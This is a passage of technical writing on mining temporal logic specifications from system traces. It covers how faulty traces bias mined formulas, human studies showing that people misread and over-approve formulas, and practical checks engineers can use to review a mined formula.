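One method gives a solver mandatory rules that keep the formula grammatical and optional rules that make it fit the labelled traces. The solver satisfies as many of the optional rules as it can. This works well if the labelling mistakes are few and scattered. If someone has labelled every trace of a recurring fault as good, the formula that fits the most labels will usually accept the fault.

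A rule can also have a high satisfaction rate by accident. Suppose a machine sends a status message every two seconds. "Every alarm is followed by a status message within five seconds" is then always true, but it would also be true of any other event. *Mine Locally, Verify Globally* (2026) attributes this confusion of co-occurrence with implication to the scores that miners borrowed from association rule analysis, and uses a shuffle test to check for it. For example, an engineer could move the alarms to random times and leave the rest of the data unchanged. If the rule scored just as well, it would have nothing to do with alarms. Such a test can expose an empty rule, but a rule mined from a controller that always reacts to an alarm in the wrong way would pass, because the reaction really does depend on the alarm.

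Several papers deal with "imperfect" traces. Reger, Barringer and Rydeheard, in *Automata-based Pattern Mining from Imperfect Traces*, define these as traces that do not exactly satisfy the system's intended specification. They extend existing pattern miners with an edit distance, which measures how many changes it takes to turn one sequence into another. *Learning temporal specifications from imperfect traces* extracts formulas from a Bayesian model of behaviour patterns, and criticizes existing miners for making it hard to include expert input. Peng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PURLTL*, address the problem for linear temporal logic formulas and traces from testing.

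Reger and colleagues' definition refers to the intended specification, which a miner doesn't have. A miner can instead measure how far a trace departs from a pattern in the other traces, but this is a good substitute only if most of the traces are correct.

Filtering also works poorly with a falsifier, whose traces are not a random sample. A filter that removes the most extreme traces would remove the falsifier's main findings. For the diesel controller, it could have removed the oscillating trace and returned a reasonable settling time while the bug remained. An engineer who filters traces should therefore inspect the removed ones.

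### When mined rules test other programs

Frequent behaviour may also be a habit that nobody requires. In *How Good are the Specs?*, Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues (2016) measured how well existing rules for the Java API find bugs (a longer account is in *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*). They collected 182 rules that people had written from the documentation and 17 that an earlier project had mined from large traces. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects, along with 2.1 million automatically generated tests, while a monitoring tool reported every violation.

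| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 182 | 17 |
| Violations | 5,263 | 1,141 |
| Violations inspected | 652 | 200 |
| False alarms among those inspected | about 83% | about 98% |
| Rules that led to a bug | 11 | 3 |

Even the three mined rules that found bugs had a false alarm rate of almost 97%. Inspecting violations and preparing reports took an estimated 1,200 hours, or about 1.4 hours per violation inspected. The researchers reported 95 bugs in all, and developers fixed or accepted 76 of them.

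A false alarm here means that a rule forbids something harmless. The diesel case had the opposite problem, a formula that permitted something harmful, but the cause is similar, since a record of what programs did replaced a judgement about what they should do. Hand-written rules also did badly, so mining can't be the whole explanation. Some violations were matters of taste, such as how a program handles an output stream when closing it has no effect.

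The 98% figure comes from 17 rules about Java libraries, so it may not hold for STL formulas about engines. The researchers also judged most of the violations themselves and sent only the likely bugs to the developers. Legunsen and colleagues later repeated the study on 18 larger projects and found a false alarm rate of 86% for hand-written rules. They left out the mined rules, which had helped find few additional bugs.

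### Which uses need only a description

Whether a bug in the traces does any harm depends on how engineers use the formula:

| Use | What the formula has to be | Effect of a bug in the traces |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding legacy code | an accurate description | the formula documents the bug |
| Detecting changes | an accurate description of the old version | the old bug passes, and a repair may fail |
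| Comparing two versions | an accurate description of one of them | a bug in both versions stays hidden |
| Finding bugs | a description that a person can judge | the bug may show up as a strange value |
| Acceptance testing | the intended requirement | the bug passes |
| Safety claims | the intended requirement | the claim treats the bug as safe behaviour |

For a maintainer who has inherited old code, a formula that includes the bug is better than one that leaves it out, because the maintainer wants to know what the code does and other parts of the system may depend on the faulty behaviour. Filtering out rare runs would make the description less accurate.

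Engineers who want to detect changes also need a faithful record of the old version. When a new version fails a test based on that record, they know something has changed but still have to find out whether the change is a mistake. Similarly, when production code violates a formula mined from a prototype, the discrepancy is worth investigating, but either version could be faulty.

Jin and colleagues list bug-finding as one of the two main applications of mining. To search for an oscillation directly, an engineer would have to write a formula specifying its amplitude, frequency and starting time, which are all unknown. Mining a settling time avoids this, because the falsifier tests each candidate formula by looking for a run that settles later or less closely than any so far. The engineer doesn't need an exact requirement beforehand, but has to know enough to reject the mined one, as the engineers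 did with the diesel controller.

Other people rely on acceptance tests and safety claims to rule out unacceptable behaviour. If a supplier mines the acceptance test from the finished product, the product will almost certainly pass, whatever faults it has. A customer who agrees to "within 13 units from 3 seconds" has accepted the swinging pressure, probably without knowing it. Before the formula is used as an acceptance test or safety claim, someone has to decide that 13 units is acceptable for a reason independent of what the controller does, such as that the pipes can withstand it.

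People can also reuse a formula for purposes it wasn't mined for. An engineer may mine it to document old code, a colleague may copy it into the test suite, and a few years later it may appear in a contract. To prevent this, the file containing the formula should record which version of the system it came from, which inputs the engineers tried, and who, if anyone, approved the numbers in it.

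## Whether people can read the formulas: interpretability claims and experiments

Anyone deciding whether 13 units of pressure is acceptable must first understand what the formula allows. Researchers who mine temporal logic formulas often treat this as easy and call their formulas "interpretable". In experiments, trained people can usually put a short formula into words, but they are much less reliable at telling from a formula whether a system will behave as they want.

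### The claim

There are good reasons to expect mined formulas to be readable. Many are short, their symbols have fixed meanings, and someone who knows the notation can turn them into sentences. A neural network that sorts good runs from bad may contain thousands of numbers that mean little by themselves, whereas the 155.5 in the gearbox formula is a speed in miles per hour that an engineer can compare with the intended speed.

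The word "interpretable" appears in the title of *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022), and Mohammadinejad and colleagues used it in the title of a 2020 paper on classifying time series. Recent papers make related claims. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) contrasts natural language, which is ambiguous, with formal specifications, whose syntax and semantics are well defined. Because the notation is well defined, two computers will get the same answer on whether a trace satisfies a formula, but two people may still read the formula differently. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), which describes a robot that translates English instructions into temporal logic before acting, comes closer to a claim about people. According to the paper, inspecting the translation, along with a map of the objects it refers to, addresses whether the robot has the task the user intended.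 This only works if the person inspecting the formula would notice a wrong one.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined the evidence for such claims. They searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of those 25 cited social science research in support, and none of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. The search would have missed studies that use another word, such as "understandability".

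Siu and colleagues also quote some of the formulas that these methods produce. One that they call simple is

$$(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)\vee(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_3),$$

where $\varphi_1=\Box_{[470,491]}(z<1.69)$, $\varphi_2=\Box_{[473,490]}(v_y\ge 3.31)$ and $\varphi_3=\Diamond_{[473,491]}(y<10.54)$. In words, if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ has to stay at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise, $y$ has to drop below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. The translation is accurate, but it doesn't make clear what sort of behaviour the formula describes. A reader could also easily miss that the formula allows anything at all before time 470.

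### From reading to predicting

Someone who says they understand a formula may mean that they can

- put it into words;
- decide whether a particular trace satisfies it;
- decide whether every trace that satisfies it is acceptable.

The mined formula for the faulty pressure controller, "from 3 seconds onwards the pressure stays within 13 units of its target", is easy to put into words and to check against a table of readings. But to see what is wrong with it, the reader has to imagine a pressure that swings back and forth forever, which the formula allows but doesn't explicitly describe.

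Before using a mined formula $\varphi$ in place of the intended requirement $\psi$, an engineer needs to know whether every trace that satisfies $\varphi$ also satisfies $\psi$. One trace that satisfies $\varphi$ but not $\psi$ is enough to show that this is false, but someone has to think of it. A robot that can move in four directions has $4^{30}$, or about $10^{18}$, possible paths of 30 steps, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

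People seem to find it harder to work out what a specification implies than to read its symbols. Siu and colleagues cite a study of students learning Z, another specification language. The students were right 89% of the time about the symbols, 79% about logical implications and 63% about incomplete operations.

### Common misreadings

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied how people read and write linear temporal logic. The project began after two of them heard a roboticist introduce the logic at a research colloquium and get part of it wrong, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They surveyed students in an applied logic course and researchers who had used the logic before. The table gives the proportion of wrong answers when people translated formulas into English and English into formulas:

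| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

These figures partly support mining. People made about twice as many mistakes when writing formulas as when reading them, and a miner does the writing for them. The error rates may also be higher than in ordinary use, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round.

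One common mistake was to read an "always" into a formula that has none. Without "always" in front, "If the red light is on, it is on three steps later" applies only at the first moment of the trace. Four of the researchers and four of the 11 students got this wrong. An engineer who misread a mined formula this way would think it restricted the whole run when it restricted only the start.

Readers had even more trouble with "until". In temporal logic, "the heater is on until the water reaches 60 degrees" is false if the water never gets that hot. In everyday English, many people would accept the sentence anyway. Nine of the 11 students and two of the researchers read "until" in this weaker sense.

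Another formula required that whenever the red light is on, it is off at the next step and on again at the step after that. Eight answers described a light that blinks forever. They overlooked that a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, just as a trace without disturbances satisfies a settling-time formula. This empty case is one of the main things to check in a mined formula.

Researchers who specialize in temporal logic also make mistakes. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a follow-up by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, surveyed people at a 2023 symposium on the version of the logic for traces that end, the version Bathie and colleagues' miner uses. The 24 respondents, who may have included some colleagues of the attendees, got 20% of the descriptions wrong and 34% of the formulas they had to write. Some were in a hurry because the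 organizers had set aside 15 minutes.

More recent data come from an online tutor that Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common mistake was imagining an "always" that wasn't in the formula. The users were learners, though, and the tutor is designed to give them more of the questions they find difficult.

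### Putting the formula into English

If the notation is the obstacle, one remedy is to show people English sentences instead. Czepa, Amiri and colleagues had 215 participants write specifications, and those written with English-like patterns were more often correct than those in linear temporal logic.

Henkel, Hauff and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic adaptation and investigation of the understandability of a formal pattern language*, tested how well people understand such patterns. The first group of participants were contacts at a car manufacturer, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. For each question, participants saw a sentence and a timing diagram, and judged whether the behaviour in the diagram satisfied the sentence. For most of the patterns common in industry, people's intuitive reading matched the formal meaning. Even people trained in logic got some edge cases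 wrong.

Some of the ambiguity was in the patterns. While preparing the study, Henkel and colleagues noticed that their language used one phrase in two senses. "The light is on after at most 2 seconds" meant that the light had to stay on from then on. "If the driver brakes, then the light is on after at most 2 seconds" meant only that it had to come on for some time. (The light is an invented example, and the real patterns use letters instead.) They called this an oversight. Someone who read both sentences in a specification could not tell that the phrase had two meanings. Rewording the patterns improved understanding considerably in several cases, but also introduced new, less serious ambiguities.

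A mined formula written in English therefore has some of the problems that formal notation was supposed to solve. It may still be the better choice for people who don't know the symbols.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues tested whether people could predict what a formula permits. Their 62 participants came from a pool of volunteers at MIT and from formal methods research groups, who study mathematical ways of specifying and checking systems. They saw a grid with a blue team and, in some cases, red players who stood still. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into a red player. An STL formula restricted how blue could move. Participants had to choose one of three answers:

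- the formula is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Each participant judged 30 cases after a tutorial and practice questions, and received extra money for correct answers. On average they got 13.6 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so a participant who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

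The large spread means some people were much better at this than others. If everyone had been 45% likely to answer each question correctly, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 9 points.

The experiment also compared three ways of presenting the formulas: the raw formula, an indented version in English words, and a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the words, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the three. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to be the main problem. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, although all the formulas were fairly short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

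### Accepting too much

Participants tended to approve formulas whether or not they were safe. They were right about valid formulas more often than not, but they were usually wrong about formulas that were invalid because blue could lose. Both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Finding one doesn't show that a formula is valid, because another plan that the formula allows may lose.

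This is the worse kind of error for a reviewer of mined formulas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 mined formulas are acceptable and 30 permit something dangerous. A reviewer who approves 80% of the acceptable formulas and 60% of the dangerous ones passes 56 acceptable formulas and 18 dangerous ones. About 76% of the approved formulas are then acceptable, compared with 70% before review. If the reviewer approved both groups at the same rate, the review would add no information.

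Siu and colleagues looked for the same bias in the data that Greenman and colleagues had collected on matching formulas with traces. Those participants did better overall, perhaps because they had two answers to choose from, one trace to consider and some training. But they also found it harder to recognize a mismatch than a match. In one of the three rounds, correct answers to the mismatched cases did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

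### Experience and confidence

Thirteen of the 62 participants rated their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Siu and colleagues lowered some ratings after reading people's explanations, because a few participants had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. Participants with more familiarity tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.279), and scores varied a good deal within the familiar group.

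Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Across all participants, it was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The familiar participants were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. A company that asks its formal methods specialist to approve a mined formula may therefore get a somewhat better judgement, but it shouldn't rely much on how confident the specialist sounds.

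### Asking people for examples

People may do badly because they judge too quickly. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to slow them down by making them construct examples. They recruited 55 participants, again mostly from the general public, for a similar game in which a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one space away from red players. Participants answered only "valid" or "invalid" for each of ten formulas, which were 43 to 97 symbols long.

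A control group answered without drawing paths. The other participants had to draw three paths that satisfied the formula and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied the formula and lost before answering "invalid". For one group, a program checked each path and rejected those that didn't satisfy the formula.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
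| Examples without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing examples roughly doubled the time people spent but didn't significantly improve their answers. With only about 15 people per group, the study could have missed a useful effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of examples with feedback on accuracy runs from 6 points worse than the control group to 16 points better.

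Without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew violated the formula they were supposed to satisfy. Some participants had clearly drawn nonsense to get through the task, but others made real errors, such as missing a time limit by one step or ignoring part of the formula. With feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths.

Drawing correct paths didn't always lead to correct answers. When the formula was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. The rules of the experiment probably explain much of this. An invalid formula can still allow many winning paths, so someone could understand it well enough to draw three of them and then wrongly conclude that it was valid. One participant took the better approach of looking for a way to lose, as a falsifier does: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

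Hurley and colleagues did not reproduce the bias towards acceptance. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid formulas. The evidence for the bias therefore comes mainly from the capture-the-flag experiment and the weaker pattern in the data from Greenman and colleagues. The bias is a good reason to be careful with approvals, but its strength probably depends on the task.

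### Comparing 45% with 65%

It would be a mistake to conclude from the two averages that people did 20 points better in the second experiment. Guessing gives 33% with three answers and 50% with two. As a crude correction, suppose that a participant knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest at random among $m$ answers. The expected accuracy is then

$$k+\frac{1-k}{m}.$$

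An accuracy of 45% with three possible answers gives $k = 0.18$, and 65% with two gives $k = 0.30$. By this measure, people knew the answer in fewer than a third of the cases in both experiments. This is only a rough guide because the correction doesn't account for any preference for answering "valid".

Even the smaller gap may not reflect better understanding. Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up on the task, which probably raised the average. They also used different formulas and a different tutorial.

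Their test was also too short to identify the good readers. If everyone has a 65% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is what they observed. They found no significant effect of familiarity with formal methods, but only seven participants rated themselves above 3 out of 5, and with scores this noisy they could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

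### Whether engineers would do better

Siu and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop describing formal specifications as inherently interpretable. The evidence supports this conclusion for people with little training who have to judge whether a formula guarantees a good outcome, but it is weaker for an engineer reading a mined formula about an engine.

Most participants in both STL experiments were novices, and all learned the task in one session, whereas an engineer might work with the same kind of formula for years. In older research on Z that Siu and colleagues cite, years of experience predicted correct interpretation better than the type of training did. The researchers whom Greenman and colleagues surveyed also read formulas more accurately than the students. More practice would probably help, but nobody in these experiments had practiced finding a formula's loopholes. Siu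 and colleagues point out that formal methods experts rarely do this by hand.

Participants in a grid game also can't draw on knowledge of a real machine, whereas the engineers in the diesel study recognized a strange settling time because they knew roughly what to expect. But in the Z research, when specifications referred to real things, trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning about those things instead of following the logic. An engineer who knows that pressures normally settle might likewise read "within 13 units from 3 seconds" as a description of settling and never think of the oscillation.

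Siu et al. and Hurley et al. also used formulas made for their experiments rather than mined ones. The gearbox formula has only two limits and about nine symbols, so engineers would probably find it much easier to read than the formulas in either study. Formulas whose structure is determined by the miner, like the one about times 470 to 491, may be harder to read because nobody chose their signals or time windows with a reader in mind.

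None of the experiments compared formulas with neural networks or with plots of the traces. Formulas may well be easier to judge than a neural network, as the papers that call them interpretable suggest, but they could still be too hard to judge for someone deciding whether to approve a braking system.

Both STL experiments have authors from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Siu worked on both. A replication by another group would be valuable, especially if engineers judged formulas mined from a system they had built. A short search for such studies from 2025 and 2026 found none. The tutor data are from 2025 but concern learners, and the car industry participants in the study by Henkel and colleagues judged example sentences rather than requirements for their own systems.

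In one respect, the experiments made the task easier than it is in practice, because participants knew from the game's rules exactly what counted as winning. An engineer who mines a formula often has no such rules to check it against, so even someone who reads the gearbox's mined speed limit correctly may approve it when it isn't what the designer intended.

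## How engineers can check a mined formula

Tools have generated statements about ordinary programs since about 2000. Like a mined STL formula, such a statement looks like a requirement, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it. Researchers have found that people make many mistakes when they judge a whole statement at once, which is a reason to ask engineers about particular traces instead.

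### How well people review generated statements

Daikon is a tool that runs a program many times, records the values of its variables and reports invariants, which are statements that were true in every run. Staats, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding User Understanding*, asked 30 students at two Korean universities to judge which of Daikon's invariants for three small Java classes were correct. Daikon produced the invariants from 1,000 random tests of each class. Between 65% and 83% of them were correct, and the rest held in those tests but could fail in others. Depending on the class and the university, the students on average rejected 9% to 32% of the correct invariants and accepted 26% to 59% of the incorrect ones. Grades, experience and the complexity of the invariants did not explain the errors.

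One class was a stack, a list in which programs add and remove items at the top. Its "top" function returns the special value null when the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the function returns null only when the stack is empty. This is wrong because a program can put null on the stack and read it back. More than 80% of the students mistook invariants of this kind for correct ones.

Staats and colleagues told the students to assume that the program was correct, so the experiment shows how well people notice overfitting but gives little evidence about whether they would notice a bug. To find the right answers for their own study, the researchers searched for violations automatically, with 100,000 random tests and another 24 hours of random testing, then inspected the remaining invariants by hand. For an STL formula, a falsifier can do much of the checking for overfitting, because it also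 searches for violations automatically.

*Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests* (Honfi and Micskei, 2017) examines intent more directly by measuring how well people can tell whether generated tests match a program's intended behavior. Some testing tools run a program, record its output and write tests that check for the same output next time, so they record a bug's output as the correct result. The researchers put three faults into each of two open-source projects, generated tests from the faulty code and gave 54 master's students 15 tests each. The students could run and debug the code, and they judged the tests against short comments describing what the code should do. The median error rate was 33% for tests that encoded a fault and 25% for correct tests, and only two students classified all 15 correctly.

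In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions that language models had written for short functions. An assertion here is a line of code that checks a function's output. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a five-point scale whether they were right or wrong.

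| | Staats and colleagues | Honfi | Kaufman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 30 students | 54 master's students | 86 programmers |
| Standard | the code, assumed correct | comments on what the code should do | the code, assumed correct, and a description |
| Correct statements rejected | 9–32% | 25% (median) | 26% |
| Wrong statements accepted | 26–59% | 33% (median) | 51% |

If half of a set of assertions are correct and reviewers make errors at the same rates as the Python programmers, about 59% of the assertions they approve will be correct. With the error rates from the generated tests, about 69% will be correct.

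An engineer reviewing a formula about a controller might do better than these reviewers, because most of them had never seen the code before. But the functions they reviewed were short, and most of the statements described a single call, whereas an STL formula describes signals over time. In two of the studies, reviewers could also in principle answer every question from the code they were given, whereas an engineer can't determine from the controller's code whether 13 units of pressure is acceptable.

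### Smaller questions

Dillig, Dillig and Aiken, in *Automated Error Diagnosis Using Abductive Inference* (2012), made a similar review task much easier by changing the question. When a program checker can't prove that an assertion always holds, it issues a warning, and a programmer has to decide whether the warning is a real bug or a false alarm. Their tool works out which fact the checker is missing and asks only about that. If $I$ is what the checker already knows and $\varphi$ is the assertion, the tool looks for a fact $\Gamma$ that is consistent with $I$, is as simple and general as possible, and satisfies

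$$I \wedge \Gamma \models \varphi,$$

meaning that $\varphi$ must be true whenever $I$ and $\Gamma$ both are.

In one example, the assertion is that $k+i+j > 2n$. The checker has already established that $k$ is at least 0 and that $i$ is greater than $n$, so the tool has the programmer check whether $j$ is always at least $n$ at one point in the program. The programmer can do this by reading a short loop, without thinking about $k$ or the assertion.

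The researchers tested this with 49 professional programmers and 11 warnings. Programmers who worked unaided classified 33% of the warnings correctly and took almost five minutes each. Those who answered the tool's questions got 90% right in under a minute.

The programmers were answering questions of fact, and no program can work out the answer to a question about what a designer wants. But engineers could divide the review of an STL formula in the same way. The computer would find a trace and work out what the formula says about it, and the engineer would only have to say whether that trace is acceptable. Several of the following checks do this, though the evidence for them is uneven:

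| Check | What it asks | Evidence on people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Is the number surprising? | worked in the diesel engine study; no controlled test |
| Trace behind the number | Why is the limit where it is? | useful in single cases; no controlled test |
| Traces near the limit | Is the limit in the right place? | proposed only |
| Traces on which two formulas disagree | Is it the right condition? | proposed for STL; small questions helped programmers |
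| Vacuity | Did the event ever occur? | a program can check this |
| Independent source | Did anyone ask for this? | tested with code comments, with many errors |

### Write down the expected value

Before looking at the mined number, the engineer writes down what it should be and why, for example "within 5 units from 5 seconds, because the seals leak above 105". An engineer who has already seen "within 13 units from 3 seconds" can easily think of a reason why 13 might be fine. Reviewers also tend to accept bad statements more quickly than they reject them. The Python programmers spent an average of 97 seconds on incorrect assertions they accepted and 123 seconds on those they correctly rejected.

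The engineers in the diesel study expected a certain error threshold, and the bug was easy to see by comparison. That is one case, and no experiment has compared reviewers who write down an expected value with reviewers who don't. The Korean students wrote five invariants before they saw Daikon's and still made many mistakes, but there was no comparison group, so they might have made even more without this step.

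If the mined formula differs from what the engineer expected, either the expectation or the system needs to be rechecked. A match is weaker evidence, because the engineer may share the designer's mistake, or the miner may have stopped too early at a number that happens to look right.

### Look at the trace that sets the number

The miner can save the formula with the trace that sets its tight limit, such as the run with the highest peak. The engineer can then see whether the peak came from ordinary operation, a broken sensor, an input no driver would produce or a problem in the simulator.

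Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019), in *Are My Invariants Valid?*, give an example from software. Daikon examined a function that adds a number to a counter and inferred that the counter is always zero beforehand, because the tests happened to use each counter only once. An engineer would see this immediately from the tests, but could not tell from the invariant alone. In a sample of nearly 500 Daikon invariants from real projects, raters judged 30% valid, 40% incorrect and 30% irrelevant to the function. An engineer may therefore also want to delete a formula that is true but irrelevant.

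The engineer can also remove the trace and mine again. If a pressure limit then falls from 13 units to 6, that one trace accounted for more than half of it. Similarly, Hellendoorn and colleagues infer invariants from 100 random subsets of the tests, each containing a tenth of them, and mark an invariant as invalid if only some of the subsets support it. An engineer could refit an STL template to random subsets of the traces and see how much its parameters change.

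Neither method detects a fault that is present in every trace. If the controller always swings by 13 units, the limit stays at 13 whichever traces the engineer removes.

### Look at traces near the limit

The tight trace shows what the system did. The engineer also needs to see what else the formula would allow, including behaviour that the system has never shown. A program could generate traces that barely satisfy the formula, with a robustness just above zero, and others that barely violate it. The engineer then says which are acceptable:

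| Just inside the limit | Just outside the limit | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| acceptable | unacceptable | the limit is about right |
| acceptable | acceptable | the limit is too strict |
| unacceptable | unacceptable | the limit is too loose |
| unacceptable | acceptable | the formula measures the wrong thing |

If the limit is too loose, the engineer can find a better one by repeatedly halving the range, as the fitting routine does. Suppose that 5 units is acceptable and 13 is not. The program shows a trace that reaches 9, then one that reaches 7 or 11, depending on the answer, and so on. Three answers narrow the limit to a range of one unit. Here the engineer judges whether each value passes, whereas mining checks it against the trace.

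The engineer should see traces of several shapes, because very different behaviour can have the same robustness. All of these barely satisfy "from 3 seconds onwards the pressure stays within 13 units of its target":

- the pressure is 13 units too high at 3 seconds and then quickly settles;
- it stays 13 units too high;
- it swings between 13 units too high and 13 units too low.

An engineer might accept the short spike and reject the other two. No limit on the error can express that preference, so the engineer has to change the template.

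Engineers need a separate set of traces for each condition in a formula, because a trace that only just meets the gearbox formula's limit on vehicle speed may be far from its limit on engine speed.

This check avoids one difficulty in the grid-game experiments, where participants who had to draw their own example paths did not do significantly better. Here a program would produce the traces and guarantee that they satisfy or violate the formula. Nobody appears to have tested whether this improves engineers' decisions, and engineers would still have to recognize an unacceptable trace.

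### Find a trace on which two formulas disagree

Recordings often fit several formulas. Gupta, Komp and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations*, give a very small example. If the only recording shows a signal that is on for three steps, the designer could have meant "always on", "on at some point" or "on for the first three steps". Two more traces are enough to tell these apart:

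| Trace | Always on | On at some point | On for the first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on, off | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| off, on, on | violated | satisfied | violated |

If the designer rejects the first trace, only "always on" remains. If the designer accepts it, the second trace decides between the other two.

The same method works for the delivery robot, whose unsafe runs all took place in the cold. A program can look for a trace that satisfies "the temperature is always at least 5 °C" but violates "the gap is always at least 0.5 m". It would find, for example, a run on a warm day in which the robot comes within 0.2 m of an obstacle. The tester would call that run unsafe, which rules out the temperature formula.

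In general, a distinguishing trace for $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ satisfies

$$(\varphi_1 \wedge \neg\varphi_2)\;\vee\;(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2).$$

To tell two mined formulas apart, engineers need a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. None of the traces used for mining will work, because both formulas fit all of them. A falsifier may find one by running the system on new inputs. If the system satisfies both formulas on every input, the trace has to come from another source, such as an older version of the controller or an edited recording.

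People rarely look for counterexamples unprompted. In interviews with 10 further programmers, Kaufman and colleagues found that most of those who produced a counterexample already suspected that the assertion was wrong. In their main experiment, one function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1]. A tool that displayed those lists would probably have helped many of them see the mistake.

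Each answer eliminates at least one of the two formulas, but any formula that remains may still be wrong in a way that neither trace shows. If the engineer says "it depends", the recording usually lacks a signal, as in the test driver's hard-braking example.

### Count how often the condition applies

A program can check whether "whenever $A$ happens, $B$ follows" is only vacuously true by replacing $B$ with "false". If the formula still holds, $A$ never occurred. Printing the number of occurrences of $A$ beside the formula is even more useful. Engineers would treat "settles within 5 seconds (412 disturbances)" differently from "settles within 5 seconds (0 disturbances)", even though both would be the same formula in STL.

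The count also helps with formulas that language models write. Gupta and colleagues describe a designer who wants a web app to keep users logged in until they log out or their session expires. The language model wrote

$$\Diamond\big(p \Rightarrow X(q\;\mathcal{U}\;(r \vee s))\big),$$

where $p$ means that a user logs in, $q$ that the user continues to use the app, $r$ that the session expires and $s$ that the user logs out. $X$ means "at the next step". Because it starts with "eventually" instead of "always", the formula is true of any log that contains a moment when nobody is logging in.

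A formula can have a high count and still be wrong. A controller that responded badly to all 412 disturbances would produce the same count as one that responded well.

### Compare with an independent source

A mined formula needs support from something other than the behaviour it was mined from, such as a written requirement, a pressure rating for a pipe or an engineer's explanation. A second formula mined from the same traces provides no such support, and neither does documentation that someone wrote by reading the code.

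The students who judged generated tests had such a source, but some made mistakes where it left something out. One test involved a function that counts the ways to choose $k$ items from $n$ and was missing a check. The comment didn't mention the check, although the definition of the count implied it, and many students had trouble with that test. Another test computed a count that required a factorial too large for the program to store. The documentation said that such numbers overflow, but not what the function would return. The function correctly returned infinity, and the researchers think the students had probably expected an error message. When the source doesn't cover a case, someone has to ask the person who wrote it.

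An engineer can also give the mining tool an explanation directly. Gupta and colleagues built Janaka, which takes recordings and a designer's explanation in English. A language model proposes formulas, and the tool scores how well each fits the recordings. If none fits well enough, the tool breaks the best ones into pieces and uses a solver to build a better formula from the pieces. Janaka produced better formulas than the language model alone in 12 of 17 case studies, all of which used linear temporal logic.

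For the web app, Janaka replaced the language model's formula with

$$\Box\big(p \Rightarrow \Box(q \vee r \vee s)\big).$$

This formula fits the recordings and the explanation better, but it still doesn't match what the designer said. For example, the explanation allows a user to log in, use the app, log out and then do nothing. The formula forbids this because, after the logout, there is a moment when the user is neither using the app nor logging out, and no session is expiring. The designer could catch the mistake by looking at that one trace.

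Language models can also help check existing statements. According to *DeCon* (2025), more than 62% of the assertions that four language models wrote for a programming benchmark were incorrect. DeCon detects bad assertions by having a language model write further statements about the correct output, based on the task description and a few example inputs and outputs. An engineer could similarly have a model translate a written requirement into STL, without showing it the mined formula, and then search for traces on which the two formulas disagree. Any disagreement would be worth investigating, whichever formula was wrong, but agreement would be less informative because the model may have misread the requirement.

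An English explanation of the mined formula only restates the formula, so it is not an independent source. Comments explaining the assertions did not help the Python programmers overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion checked, the programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment.

### Reviewing the gearbox formula

The dwell-time formula for the gearbox is a good test of these checks because the longest search produced a strange minimum time in second gear, 0.0586 seconds.

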